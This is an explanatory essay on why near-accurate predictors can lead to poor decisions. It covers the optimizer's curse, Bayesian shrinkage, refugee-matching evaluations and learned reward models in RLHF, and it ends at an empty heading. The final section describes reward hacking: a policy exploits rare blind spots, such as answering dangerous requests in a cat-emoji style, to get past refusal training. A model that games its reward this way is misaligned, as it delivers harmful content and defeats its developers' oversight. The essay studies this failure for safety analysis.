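# Why accurate prediction does not guarantee good action when decisions are optimized over learned models

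## From a prediction to a decision

In decision theory and machine learning, making a choice usually involves predicting what each available action would lead to, then selecting the action with the best predicted results. Insurers and hospitals often give prediction and selection to different people, while an AI system may do both in one program. Under ideal conditions, a good enough predictor provably identifies the right action. Under other conditions, this method can fail badly even when the predictor is almost as accurate as its data allow, because searching for the action with the best predicted results tends to select actions whose results the predictor overestimates.

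### The standard recipe

A predictor here is a system that assigns probabilities or expected values to outcomes but does not itself choose actions. Most modern predictors are learned models, fitted to data by an algorithm. Statisticians grade a predictor using a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call the expected loss over a population the predictor's risk. For predictors that output probabilities, the usual loss is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what then happened, measured in nats. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69 nats, and one who gave it 90% has a log loss of 0.11.

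Some of that loss is unavoidable. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected loss given the data and a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the data into a posterior. Even the best predictor may err often. Hardt and Recht give the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule is to guess male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more, but this is often wrong because the two sexes have similar numbers of rings. A predictor is near-Bayes-optimal when its average loss on a stated distribution of questions is only slightly above that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. It can still do much worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor on particular questions or on a different distribution.

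Choosing an action also requires a utility for each outcome, a number for how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. An agent can then predict the outcomes of each action, compute its expected utility, and take the action with the highest. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories (2022) calls this the prevailing account of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that cannot be readily compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Those challenges concern whether expected utility is the right thing to maximize, but the problem examined here arises even for someone who fully accepts that it is.

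*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example that uses losses instead of utilities. Carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while wearing sunglasses has a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. At a 30% chance of rain, the expected loss is 0.16 for the umbrella and 0.30 for the sunglasses, so the umbrella is the better choice even though the day will probably be dry. The umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above 12.5%.

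High stakes push that switching point much lower. In an example from Hardt and Recht, a signal is present one time in a million, a correct detection earns 1,000,000 and a false alarm loses 100. The best rule raises the alarm when the posterior probability of a signal exceeds roughly one in 10,000. A good decision here requires a predictor that can distinguish a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, and a predictor can classify almost every case correctly without being able to do this.

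A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 12.5%". The true value of an action is its expected utility under the correct probabilities. Regret is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the action chosen. Someone who wears sunglasses when the chance of rain is 30% has a regret of 0.14, whether or not it rains.

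### Why the recipe works when everything is exact

If the posterior is correct, the decision maker computes every average exactly, and the search compares every action, then no other policy that uses the same information has a higher expected utility. Hardt and Recht prove the matching result for predictions, and the same argument applies here. A policy's overall expected utility is the average, over situations, of the expected utility of the action it picks in each one. The choice in one situation does not constrain the choice in another, so the decision maker can maximize the overall average by maximizing each term separately.

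This argument assumes that situations do not depend on earlier actions. Hutter states this restriction explicitly, with the example that taking an umbrella does not change tomorrow's weather. When actions do affect later situations, the decision maker has to compare whole policies, taking into account the situations each one leads to. The recipe still works when applied to policies. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for learning to act, notes that someone who knows the correct model of the world can in principle solve for the optimal policy. But Murphy adds that the computation is "wildly intractable" when the agent sees only part of the world.

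### A guarantee from accuracy on every action

Real estimates are never exact, so it is worth asking how much a small error costs. Write V(a) for the true value of an action and M(a) for the predictor's estimate of it. Suppose that M(a) lies within e of V(a) for every action, and that the decision maker takes the action with the highest estimate. Then regret is at most 2e. The proof is one line:

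V(best) ≤ M(best) + e ≤ M(chosen) + e ≤ V(chosen) + 2e.

The outer steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates for the best action and the chosen one. The middle step holds because the chosen action has the highest estimate.

The factor of two is the smallest that holds in general. If two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4 and both are estimated at 0.5, each estimate is off by only 0.1, but choosing between them at random can lose 0.2. Small errors often cause no loss, however. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) states that regret is zero when 2e is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best, because errors of at most e cannot then reverse their order.

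A similar bound, with a worse constant, holds for an agent that acts many times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the theorem, which Singh and Yee proved in 1994. Suppose the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, slightly below 1, and its estimate of long-run value is within e of the truth in every state. If it always takes the action that looks best on that estimate, each choice can lose up to 2γe, and the discounted sum of these losses can reach 2γe/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking ahead about a hundred steps, that comes to 198e. The survey calls the bound pessimistic but finite.

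### Why a small average error gives no such guarantee

Both bounds assume the predictor is accurate everywhere, but tests normally measure only its average error. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, a technical report on memory in AI systems, prove the 2e bound and warn that average error on validation data does not show that the bound's assumption holds.

Suppose a decision maker must choose among a million actions, the best of which is worth 0.9. A predictor rates every action exactly, except for one that is worth 0 and that it rates at 1. Its average error is only one millionth, but the decision maker takes the action with the highest rating, receives nothing, and has a regret of 0.9.

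The 2e bound still holds here, but the largest error is 1, so the bound is 2, which is too loose to be useful. The average error does not reflect how the error affects which action is chosen. Someone who picked actions at random would hit the faulty one once in a million tries. Searching a random thousand actions would find it one time in a thousand, and a complete search would find it every time, so a more thorough search makes the bad choice more likely. An ordinary audit would not help much either, since a random check of 10,000 actions would miss the fault 99 times in 100.

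Average error limits regret, but only weakly when there are many actions. Regret is at most the error on the best action plus the error on the chosen one. With N actions and a mean squared error of m, the sum of those two errors is at most √(2Nm). To guarantee a regret below 0.01 across a million actions, m would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. *Regret Minimization for Causal Inference on Large Treatment Space* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for predictors of treatment effects: when there are many possible treatments, only an unrealistically small squared error gives a meaningful guarantee. It proposes also training the predictor on whether it ranks the right actions at the top, which is closer to what matters for the decision.

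A single gross blunder among a million perfect ratings is an extreme case, but realistic predictors can have the same problem. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* derives a bound for predictors with ordinary random noise on most options and unlimited error on a few "blind spots". Once the predictor is otherwise accurate, the blind spots dominate the bound. Ordinary noise can do similar damage without any blind spots, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. A strong search may also favour actions unlike any in the training data, where a learned model has been corrected least.

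### What a near-perfect log loss can hide

Language models learn to predict text by minimizing log loss. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) shows that a low log loss also keeps a large family of other reasonable losses low, up to a constant. A forecaster graded on squared error may reasonably give a very rare event a probability of zero, but under log loss the penalty is infinite if that event occurs. Painsky and Wornell found such cases in Australian weather records, where forecasters had ruled out rain and it rained.

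Hutter's bound links log loss directly to decisions. If the losses from acting lie between 0 and 1, and the action does not influence the outcome, the regret of each decision is at most √(2d), where d is the excess log loss, meaning the predictor's expected log loss minus that of the true probabilities. Regret therefore goes to zero as d does, but when d is above zero, a forecast with lower log loss can still lead to a worse decision. In the umbrella example, suppose the true chance of rain is 30%. A forecast of 90% has an excess log loss of 1.03 nats but causes no regret, because taking the umbrella is still the right choice. A forecast of 10% has an excess of only 0.15 nats, yet it leads people to wrongly choose sunglasses over the umbrella.

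Rare disasters stretch the link much further. Suppose a flood that would do $10 billion of damage has a chance of one in a million this year, and a predictor puts the chance at one in a billion. With p for the true probability and q for the predicted one, the excess log loss is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.000006 nats.

Few benchmarks would detect that error. Yet the expected damage is $10,000, while the predictor's figure implies only $10. A decision maker who follows the recipe would therefore decline a $1,000 barrier that would prevent the damage, with a regret of $9,000. Over a million such sites, the regret adds up to $9 billion. Hutter's bound gives no protection at this scale, because 0.0034 of a $10 billion range is about $34 million per decision.

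Testing can even favour the wrong predictor. Out of ten test sets with 100,000 cases each, about nine would contain no flood, and on those nine a predictor that gives a probability of one in a billion scores slightly better than one that gives the correct probability. Log loss also unhelpfully penalizes overestimates more than underestimates here. Overstating the flood's probability a thousandfold, as one in a thousand, adds about 0.001 nats to the expected loss, some 170 times as much as understating it a thousandfold.

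Researchers who estimate rare failures have started to develop other ways to measure error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that training on expected loss leaves language models open to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. They propose a family of losses with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They used small language models to compare methods for estimating the chance of a particular output, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The ranking of the methods depended on the penalty, and a method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more heavily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead measures error in orders of magnitude, because severely understating a rare risk creates false reassurance. By that measure, the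 flood predictor is off by three orders of magnitude.

Giving rare events more weight also has a drawback. In *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) study what happens when none of the models under consideration is true. Bayes' rule then favours the model with the smallest excess log loss, which need not be the one that gives the best decisions. They worry about the opposite problem from the one in the flood example: people find the probabilities of rare events hard to specify, and a loss that is very sensitive to them can spoil the fit everywhere else. Which errors are acceptable depends on the decision, so we can't determine them by choosing a loss without considering that decision.

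Current AI shows the same gap between average prediction and performance, since two systems with the same average log loss can differ a great deal in what they can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes log loss on text as an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But the measure does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to carry out tasks. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) holds the first-stage log loss of openly available models constant and finds that their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as the frontier of those models. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

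### Four conditions

Regret splits exactly into three parts: the amount by which the predictor underrates the best action, plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one, plus any shortfall of the chosen action's estimate from that of the best action. (A complete search makes the last part zero or negative.) All three take for granted that the estimates concern the quantity the decision depends on, and that someone has managed to compute them. Assume also, except where a later passage drops the assumption, that the decision maker knows the true utility function. Prediction then suffices for good action under four conditions:

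1. The right question. The predictor must estimate what would happen if the decision maker took each action. A correct answer to a neighbouring question, such as what usually happened to people who took it, may recommend something else.
2. Accuracy at the action chosen. The estimate must be close to the truth for the action that the search ends up selecting, and must not underrate the best action so far that a worse one wins. Accuracy on typical actions is no substitute.
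3. An affordable expected value. Correct probabilities are of little use if averaging over the outcomes takes more computation than the decision maker has.
4. A feasible search. The decision maker must be able to find an action whose estimated value is at or near the top, among what may be an astronomical number of candidates.

The second and fourth conditions are in tension. Widening the search adds candidates that the predictor might overrate, so a predictor that is accurate enough for choosing among ten actions may be far too inaccurate for choosing among a billion.

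## Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. Disappointment, the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value, is therefore positive on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. It arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that if analysts repeated their study of an option many times, their estimates would average out to its true value.

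### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

In Smith and Winkler's setup, an option's true value is the expected utility that analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when the full calculation would cost millions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their main examples and gives a short proof of the curse. With V for true values and M for estimates, as before,

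M(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ M(chosen) − V(best) ≥ M(best) − V(best).

No option is worth more than the best one, and the chosen option has the highest estimate. Disappointment, the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. Which option is truly best does not depend on the noise, so that error averages zero. Average disappointment is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever noise can lift another option's estimate above that of the best.

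A simple example has three options, each worth zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of three such draws averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about 4.9 with a million. It grows slowly because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. Errors with heavier tails can make it much larger.

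Errors that the options share do less harm than independent ones. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the decision maker picks an overestimated option three times in four, because at least one estimate is too high that often. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the winning estimate is too high only half the time, and average disappointment is zero. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. An error in that estimate can make every plan look better than it is without changing which plan looks best.

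### Disappointment and regret

With three worthless options, disappointment is 0.85 but regret is zero, since no other choice would have been better. Smith and Winkler also studied three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a noise of 1. A simulation error made the disappointment figures they printed in 2006 too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. The table below adds the average regret.

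| Gap Δ | Disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Average regret | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | all equal |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 92% |

Disappointment falls steadily as the options differ more in value. Regret rises and then falls, because choosing the wrong option loses little value when the options are nearly equal and rarely happens when they are far apart.

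The figures printed in 2006 closely match the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option, not of the option chosen. In *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms should read the results of experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call this quantity the global winner's curse and call disappointment the selective winner's curse. They point out that the selective curse minus the global curse is exactly regret, which is why regret in the table equals the corrected figure minus the printed one.

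Regret depends only on which option the decision maker picks, so lowering the winner's estimate cannot reduce regret unless it changes the winner. In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that picking the treatment with the highest average result produced the least regret whenever the treatments differed. Other methods better predicted how the winner would perform, at least when the treatments were similar. One such method uses part of the data to choose the winner and the rest to estimate its value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 blog post, proves that this removes the bias if the two sets of estimates are independent and unbiased. But it also leaves less data for choosing the winner, so the choice may get worse.

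In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the "curse" is an over-optimistic estimate of what the decisions will yield, and that the decisions may still be sensible. His example is a decision tree in which someone must choose between two options in each of many situations. Choosing the option with the higher estimate each time is reasonable, but averaging the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree.

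This defence works when all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, because the option with the highest estimate then also has the highest expected value. Suppose the true values and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations s and t. If there are n options and c is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning estimate averages c√(s² + t²), while the winning option's true value averages cs²/√(s² + t²).

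In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a case like this with 30 charitable programmes. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the noise in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The formulas give an average of 228 lives for the highest estimate, 183 for the true effect of the programme with that estimate, and 204 for the true effect of the best programme, so disappointment is about 46 lives and regret about 22. In the simulations, the top-ranked programme was truly the best a little more than half the time. Adding more programmes would raise c, which would increase the disappointment but also the number of lives saved, so a wider search is worthwhile in this case.

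### When the noise is unequal

The defence fails when some estimates are noisier than others. If a fourth option, known to be worth exactly 0.5, is added to the three worthless ones, it is the best choice. But about two times in three, at least one of the noisy estimates exceeds 0.5, and the decision maker picks a worthless option.

To choose well, the decision maker has to take into account how reliable each estimate is. Suppose true values have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After seeing an estimate with normal noise of standard deviation t, the posterior mean, which is the average true value given that estimate, is the estimate multiplied by

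1 / (1 + t²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage toward the prior. An estimate of 1.5 with noise 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.8 and a posterior mean of 1.2. An estimate of 3 with noise 2 has a multiplier of 0.2 and a posterior mean of 0.6. Someone who picks the higher estimate therefore gets 0.6 less, on average, than the other option would give. The noisier option would need an estimate above 6 to be the better choice.

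titotal tested this with 15 "grounded" programmes, with the same noise as before, and 15 "speculative" ones with four times as much. Both groups had the same distribution of true effects. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative programme 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Someone who ignored the speculative programmes entirely saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinking every estimate before ranking did better still. It led to a grounded programme 90% of the time, and this choice between the two groups was right about 75% of the time, compared with 30% without shrinkage.

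These results depend on how large the noise is relative to the spread of true values. If the real effects of speculative programmes had been four times as varied, as their errors were, both groups would have had the same multiplier. Learned models commonly have unequal noise because their training data include many examples of some actions and few of others.

### Why an exact posterior mean is immune

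Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior using Bayes' rule, then choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the noise model are right, this removes the curse. Each option's posterior mean is the average of its true value given the data. This also holds for the chosen option, because the data determine which option that is. Its average disappointment is therefore zero given any particular data, and so zero overall. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* presents this proof and adds that choosing by posterior means gives at least as much true value, on average, as choosing by the raw estimates.

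Unbiased estimates disappoint while shrunken ones do not because the two are right on average over different groups of cases. Among options with a true value of 3, unbiased estimates average 3. But among options with an estimate of 3 and a noise of 2, true values average 0.6 under the prior used above. A decision maker knows the estimate but not the true value, so the second average is the relevant one. Smith and Winkler write that "the key issue here is proper conditioning," as quoted in a reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

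*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes a general version of the argument from the statistician Philip Dawid. A posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether someone chose the quantity before or after seeing the data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves this for cases where selection acts on true values and estimates jointly, as it does when a firm picks from many different product changes.

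There are exceptions. Suppose a consultant repeats a study of one project until the result looks good, then reports only the last attempt. A client who updates on that report as if it were the only study will be too optimistic, because the client's posterior does not account for how the consultant selected the data.

### Wrong priors and approximate posteriors

In practice nobody has the exact prior. Suppose true values and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, but the decision maker believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2. The right multiplier is 0.5, but the decision maker uses 0.8, which removes only 40% of the disappointment. If all the noise is equal, the ranking is still right. But in the example with unequal noise, the wider prior gives the reliable option a posterior mean of 1.41 and the noisy one 1.5, so the decision maker wrongly picks the noisy option, just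 as they would have without correcting the estimates.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that errors are usually of this kind, because people who know little tend to choose priors that are too wide. Smith and Winkler suggest estimating the prior partly from the options themselves, so that each estimate shrinks toward a mix of a prior guess and the average of all the estimates. This helps when there are many comparable options. But real differences between the options and noise both contribute to the spread of the estimates, and titotal points out that separating the two is difficult when nobody observes the true values.

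An approximate posterior causes the same problem even if the prior is right. Under squared error, a Bayes-optimal predictor outputs the exact posterior mean. Let r(a) be the amount by which a real predictor's output for option a exceeds that mean. Given the data, the chosen option is worth its exact posterior mean on average, so the average disappointment equals the average of r(chosen). Searching for the highest output favours options where r is large. Suppose a million options all have an exact posterior mean of 0, and r is independent normal noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictor will then overestimate the chosen option by about 0.49 on average. Near-Bayes-optimal predictors therefore still suffer from the curse, although a search has less error to exploit.

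One reader of Muehlhauser objected that the Bayesian correction only produces a new batch of estimates, so either the first batch was careless or the same problem arises again. The objection fails for exact posterior means, since the proof covers whichever option the decision maker picks, but it holds for approximate ones, which are all that anyone has outside toy examples. Repeating the correction would help only if each round added information about the remaining errors.

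The dispute has had practical consequences in philanthropy. GiveWell, an American organization that recommends charities, has to compare programmes backed by evidence of very different quality. In a 2011 post, quoted in the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that rough expected-value estimates need a Bayesian adjustment. He thought that formal calculations could rarely provide this adjustment, and that most attempts did not lower the estimates enough. GiveWell therefore relied partly on judgement and preferred strong evidence to high estimates.

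In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith, formerly GiveWell's main contact for its cost-effectiveness models, argues that any particular prior is very hard to defend under deep uncertainty. One example is deworming where infections are light. The case for it relies on extrapolating from a study in an area with much heavier infections, using many discounts and assumptions. Smith would favour programmes that look good under several different models.

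Critics replied that any particular prior is just as hard to attack, and that counting the models which favour a programme also selects among noisy scores and so has its own curse. The second reply seems correct, because giving up explicit probabilities does not remove the bias. But it doesn't show that the Bayesian correction works when the prior is badly wrong, which was Smith's main concern.

GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the curse, but it does discount weak evidence. According to titotal, it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming by 0.13 because the estimate rests largely on follow-ups to one experiment. titotal doubts this is enough, because if two programmes receive the same scrutiny and one remains much more uncertain, comparing their estimates directly still favours the uncertain one. A commenter argued that the curse matters little because causes differ so much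 in their impact. The shrinkage formula supports this argument when real differences are large compared with the noise, but supports it less for speculative causes, where the noise may be as large as the differences.

### Promised and real gains in refugee matching

The curse also affects studies that use a predictor both to choose decisions and to evaluate them. Nobody can observe how a refugee sent to one city would have fared in another, so researchers often use a learned model to fill in the missing outcomes. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation. They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, optimized decisions with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 judged the new decisions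 with exactly the same model used to choose them. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy as a reason to trust the result.

A common safeguard is to choose a decision with one model and evaluate it with another fitted to separate data. This works when the models' errors are independent noise, but fails when both models are wrong in the same way. Bastani and colleagues give an example with a single adjustable treatment, such as a dose. Suppose the benefit rises steadily from 0 at a dose of 0 to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data from randomly assigned doses, has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.003. Its prediction is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 but the real benefit is 0. A second line fitted to fresh data would be the same, so evaluating the choice with it would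 not reveal the error.

More flexible models can avoid this error but have others. Their designers keep them from fitting noise by pulling predictions toward a default where data are scarce, and Bastani and colleagues show that an optimizer can exploit this bias too.

Bastani and colleagues studied algorithms that assign refugees to places where they are likely to find work. Two well-known studies, Bansak and colleagues (2018) and Ahani and colleagues (2021), had estimated that better matching would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated the American setting with 43 locations. Each simulated refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal score and a location score. Some refugees and locations had higher scores than others, but no refugee was especially suited to any location. Every location also had a fixed number of slots, and all the slots were filled,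 so no assignment could raise total expected employment.

The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The model-based estimates of the gain were around 60%. As with the three worthless options, regret was zero and the entire estimated gain was disappointment. For one of the three model types, checking the assignments with models trained on resampled data did not reduce the bias.

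Inverse probability weighting avoids this bias. It uses only the refugees whom the old process sent where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to the less likely placements. It needs no model of employment, but with 43 locations few refugees qualify, so its estimates were too noisy to settle the question. Bastani and colleagues consider it most dangerous to have enough data to train models that look accurate but too little to check the decisions based on them.

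They also say that their simulation does not show real refugee matching to be ineffective, and later evidence suggests that it works. They had sent their criticism privately to the researchers behind the original estimates. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) then re-evaluated matching in the United States using inverse probability weighting and related methods. The estimated gains were similar in size to the original ones, and most were statistically significant. One of the tests used the same data and models as the 2018 study.

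A randomized trial in Switzerland gives more direct evidence. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly assigned about 2,000 refugee cases to receive either an algorithm's recommendation of a canton or one that imitated the existing procedure. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers, who made the final decision, knew which kind of recommendation each case received. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that the algorithm's recommendations raised employment. Both groups had identical quotas for each canton, so the gain could not have come just from sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

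## Learned reward models: low test error and high regret

In the refugee studies, researchers chose among a fixed set of placements. A chatbot's options are all the answers that a language model could write. To decide which answers it should favour, developers often use a reward model, a learned model that scores answers by quality. Favouring high-scoring answers both selects among noisy estimates and moves the chatbot towards kinds of answers that the reward model's training data barely covered. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting failure an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low error on data like its training data, but the policy that maximizes its scores has high regret.

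### From human judgments to a trained policy

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people say which answer they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. They normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

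where r is the reward. An answer whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher wins 95% of the time. Developers test the reward model on comparisons that they held back from training.

Next, they train the language model, which serves as the policy, against the reward model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most versions also include a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The policy then maximizes

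average score − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy. This divergence is the excess log loss that the reference policy would have as a predictor of the new policy's answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

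Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model generates n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but can worsen the effects of a flawed reward model. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from ordinary sampling is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 nats for 64 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

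Both methods change which answers the reward model scores. The human comparisons cover answers that the reference policy tends to produce. If a kind of answer appears once in a million times, people will have judged few or no examples of it. But if the reward model overrates that kind of answer, training makes it steadily more common, until the policy may give it most of the time. The reward model's error on the original data does not change. Low test error normally predicts low error in use because the cases in use resemble the test cases, and training the policy removes that resemblance.

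### When low error guarantees low regret

Fluri and colleagues ask which data would make a reward model safe to optimize. They set one limit, ε, on the reward model's average error on the data, and another on the policy's regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. A data distribution is safe if, for every reward model within the error limit, maximizing that model's scores produces a policy within the regret limit.

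The first theorem shows that optimizing a learned reward model is safe if the data distribution gives every action in every situation a positive probability and the model's average error is low enough. With an error that low, the model has to be nearly right even about the rarest cases, so the policy that scores highest under it is also a good one.

The limit on average error needed to guarantee low regret depends on the probability of the rarest case in the data. When the decision is a single choice among answers and the rarest answer has probability p, an average error of ε means that the errors on the best answer and the chosen one can add up to as much as ε/p. Regret can be as large as that sum. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 when the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million, the average error must be below one in ten million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there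 are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 fragments, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. No test could confirm an average error small enough to guarantee low regret in that case.

The next result uses an error limit, ε, that developers could meet. If some policy has regret above a chosen regret limit, and everything it does has a total probability below ε in the data, then the data distribution is unsafe. The proof constructs a reward model that is right about everything else but gives its highest scores to what the bad policy does. The bad policy therefore maximizes the model's scores, but what it does is so rare in the data that the model's average error stays within ε.

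In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. From the training data, the reward model learns to score refusals highly and harmful answers poorly. But harmful answers can be written in many styles, and some, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, hardly ever appear in the data.

Suppose the cat-emoji style makes up one in a million of the answers in the data, a refusal is worth 0.9, and a harmful answer is worth 0. If the reward model gives harmful answers in that style a score of 1, it misrates them by 1, which adds only one in a million to its average error. A developer who accepts an average error of one in a thousand therefore leaves room for a thousand such mistakes. A policy that maximizes the scores will answer every dangerous request in the cat-emoji style, with a regret of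 0.9 on each one. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reliably fix this, because even 200,000 answers would probably include no example of the style.

The developer could add cat-emoji examples, but the shares of the data have to add up to 1. Suppose the error limit is one in a thousand and there are a thousand harmful styles. However the developer divides up the data, at least one style makes up no more than a thousandth of it, and a reward model could misrate that style and stay within the limit. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe when there are enough bad policies, no two of which take the same action in the same situation. Fluri argues that this condition is not especially unusual, because a chatbot can give bad answers in so many ways.

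For training without a penalty, the paper also gives an exact test, a set of linear inequalities that a data distribution satisfies if and only if it is safe. But writing the inequalities requires knowing the true reward, so the test is usable only in toy problems.

### Adding a penalty for departing from the reference policy

Adding a penalty to the training objective does not remove the problem. A small enough error still guarantees an acceptable policy, but a data distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to what the worst policy does. Fluri and colleagues prove a separate theorem for RLHF, in which the comparisons come from the reference policy and training includes a KL penalty. Low error does not guarantee low regret there if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this condition to hold in practice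 because language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

A calculation shows why the penalty is too weak. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). Suppose the reference policy almost always refuses a dangerous request but gives one harmful answer one time in a million, and that this answer is worth 1 less than a refusal. With β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the harmful answer half the time if the reward model overrates it by 2.4. Of this, 1 makes up for the difference in true value, and β ln(1,000,000) = 1.4 offsets the penalty. The overrating adds 2.4 in a million to the average error. An answer a thousand times rarer would have to be overrated by 3.1, but this would add only 3.1 in a billion to the average error.

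These negative results all concern the worst case. Fluri notes that the definition ignores how likely training is to produce the faulty reward model, and that deep learning often does better than its worst case. A real reward model might recognize a bomb recipe in any style, in which case the rarity of the cat-emoji style would do no harm. Fluri offers the theorems as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot past its refusals, and as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. That reading seems fair. The theorems rule out using low test error as the only proof of safety, but experiments are needed to measure how often real training produces such flaws.

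### A stricter demand on rewards

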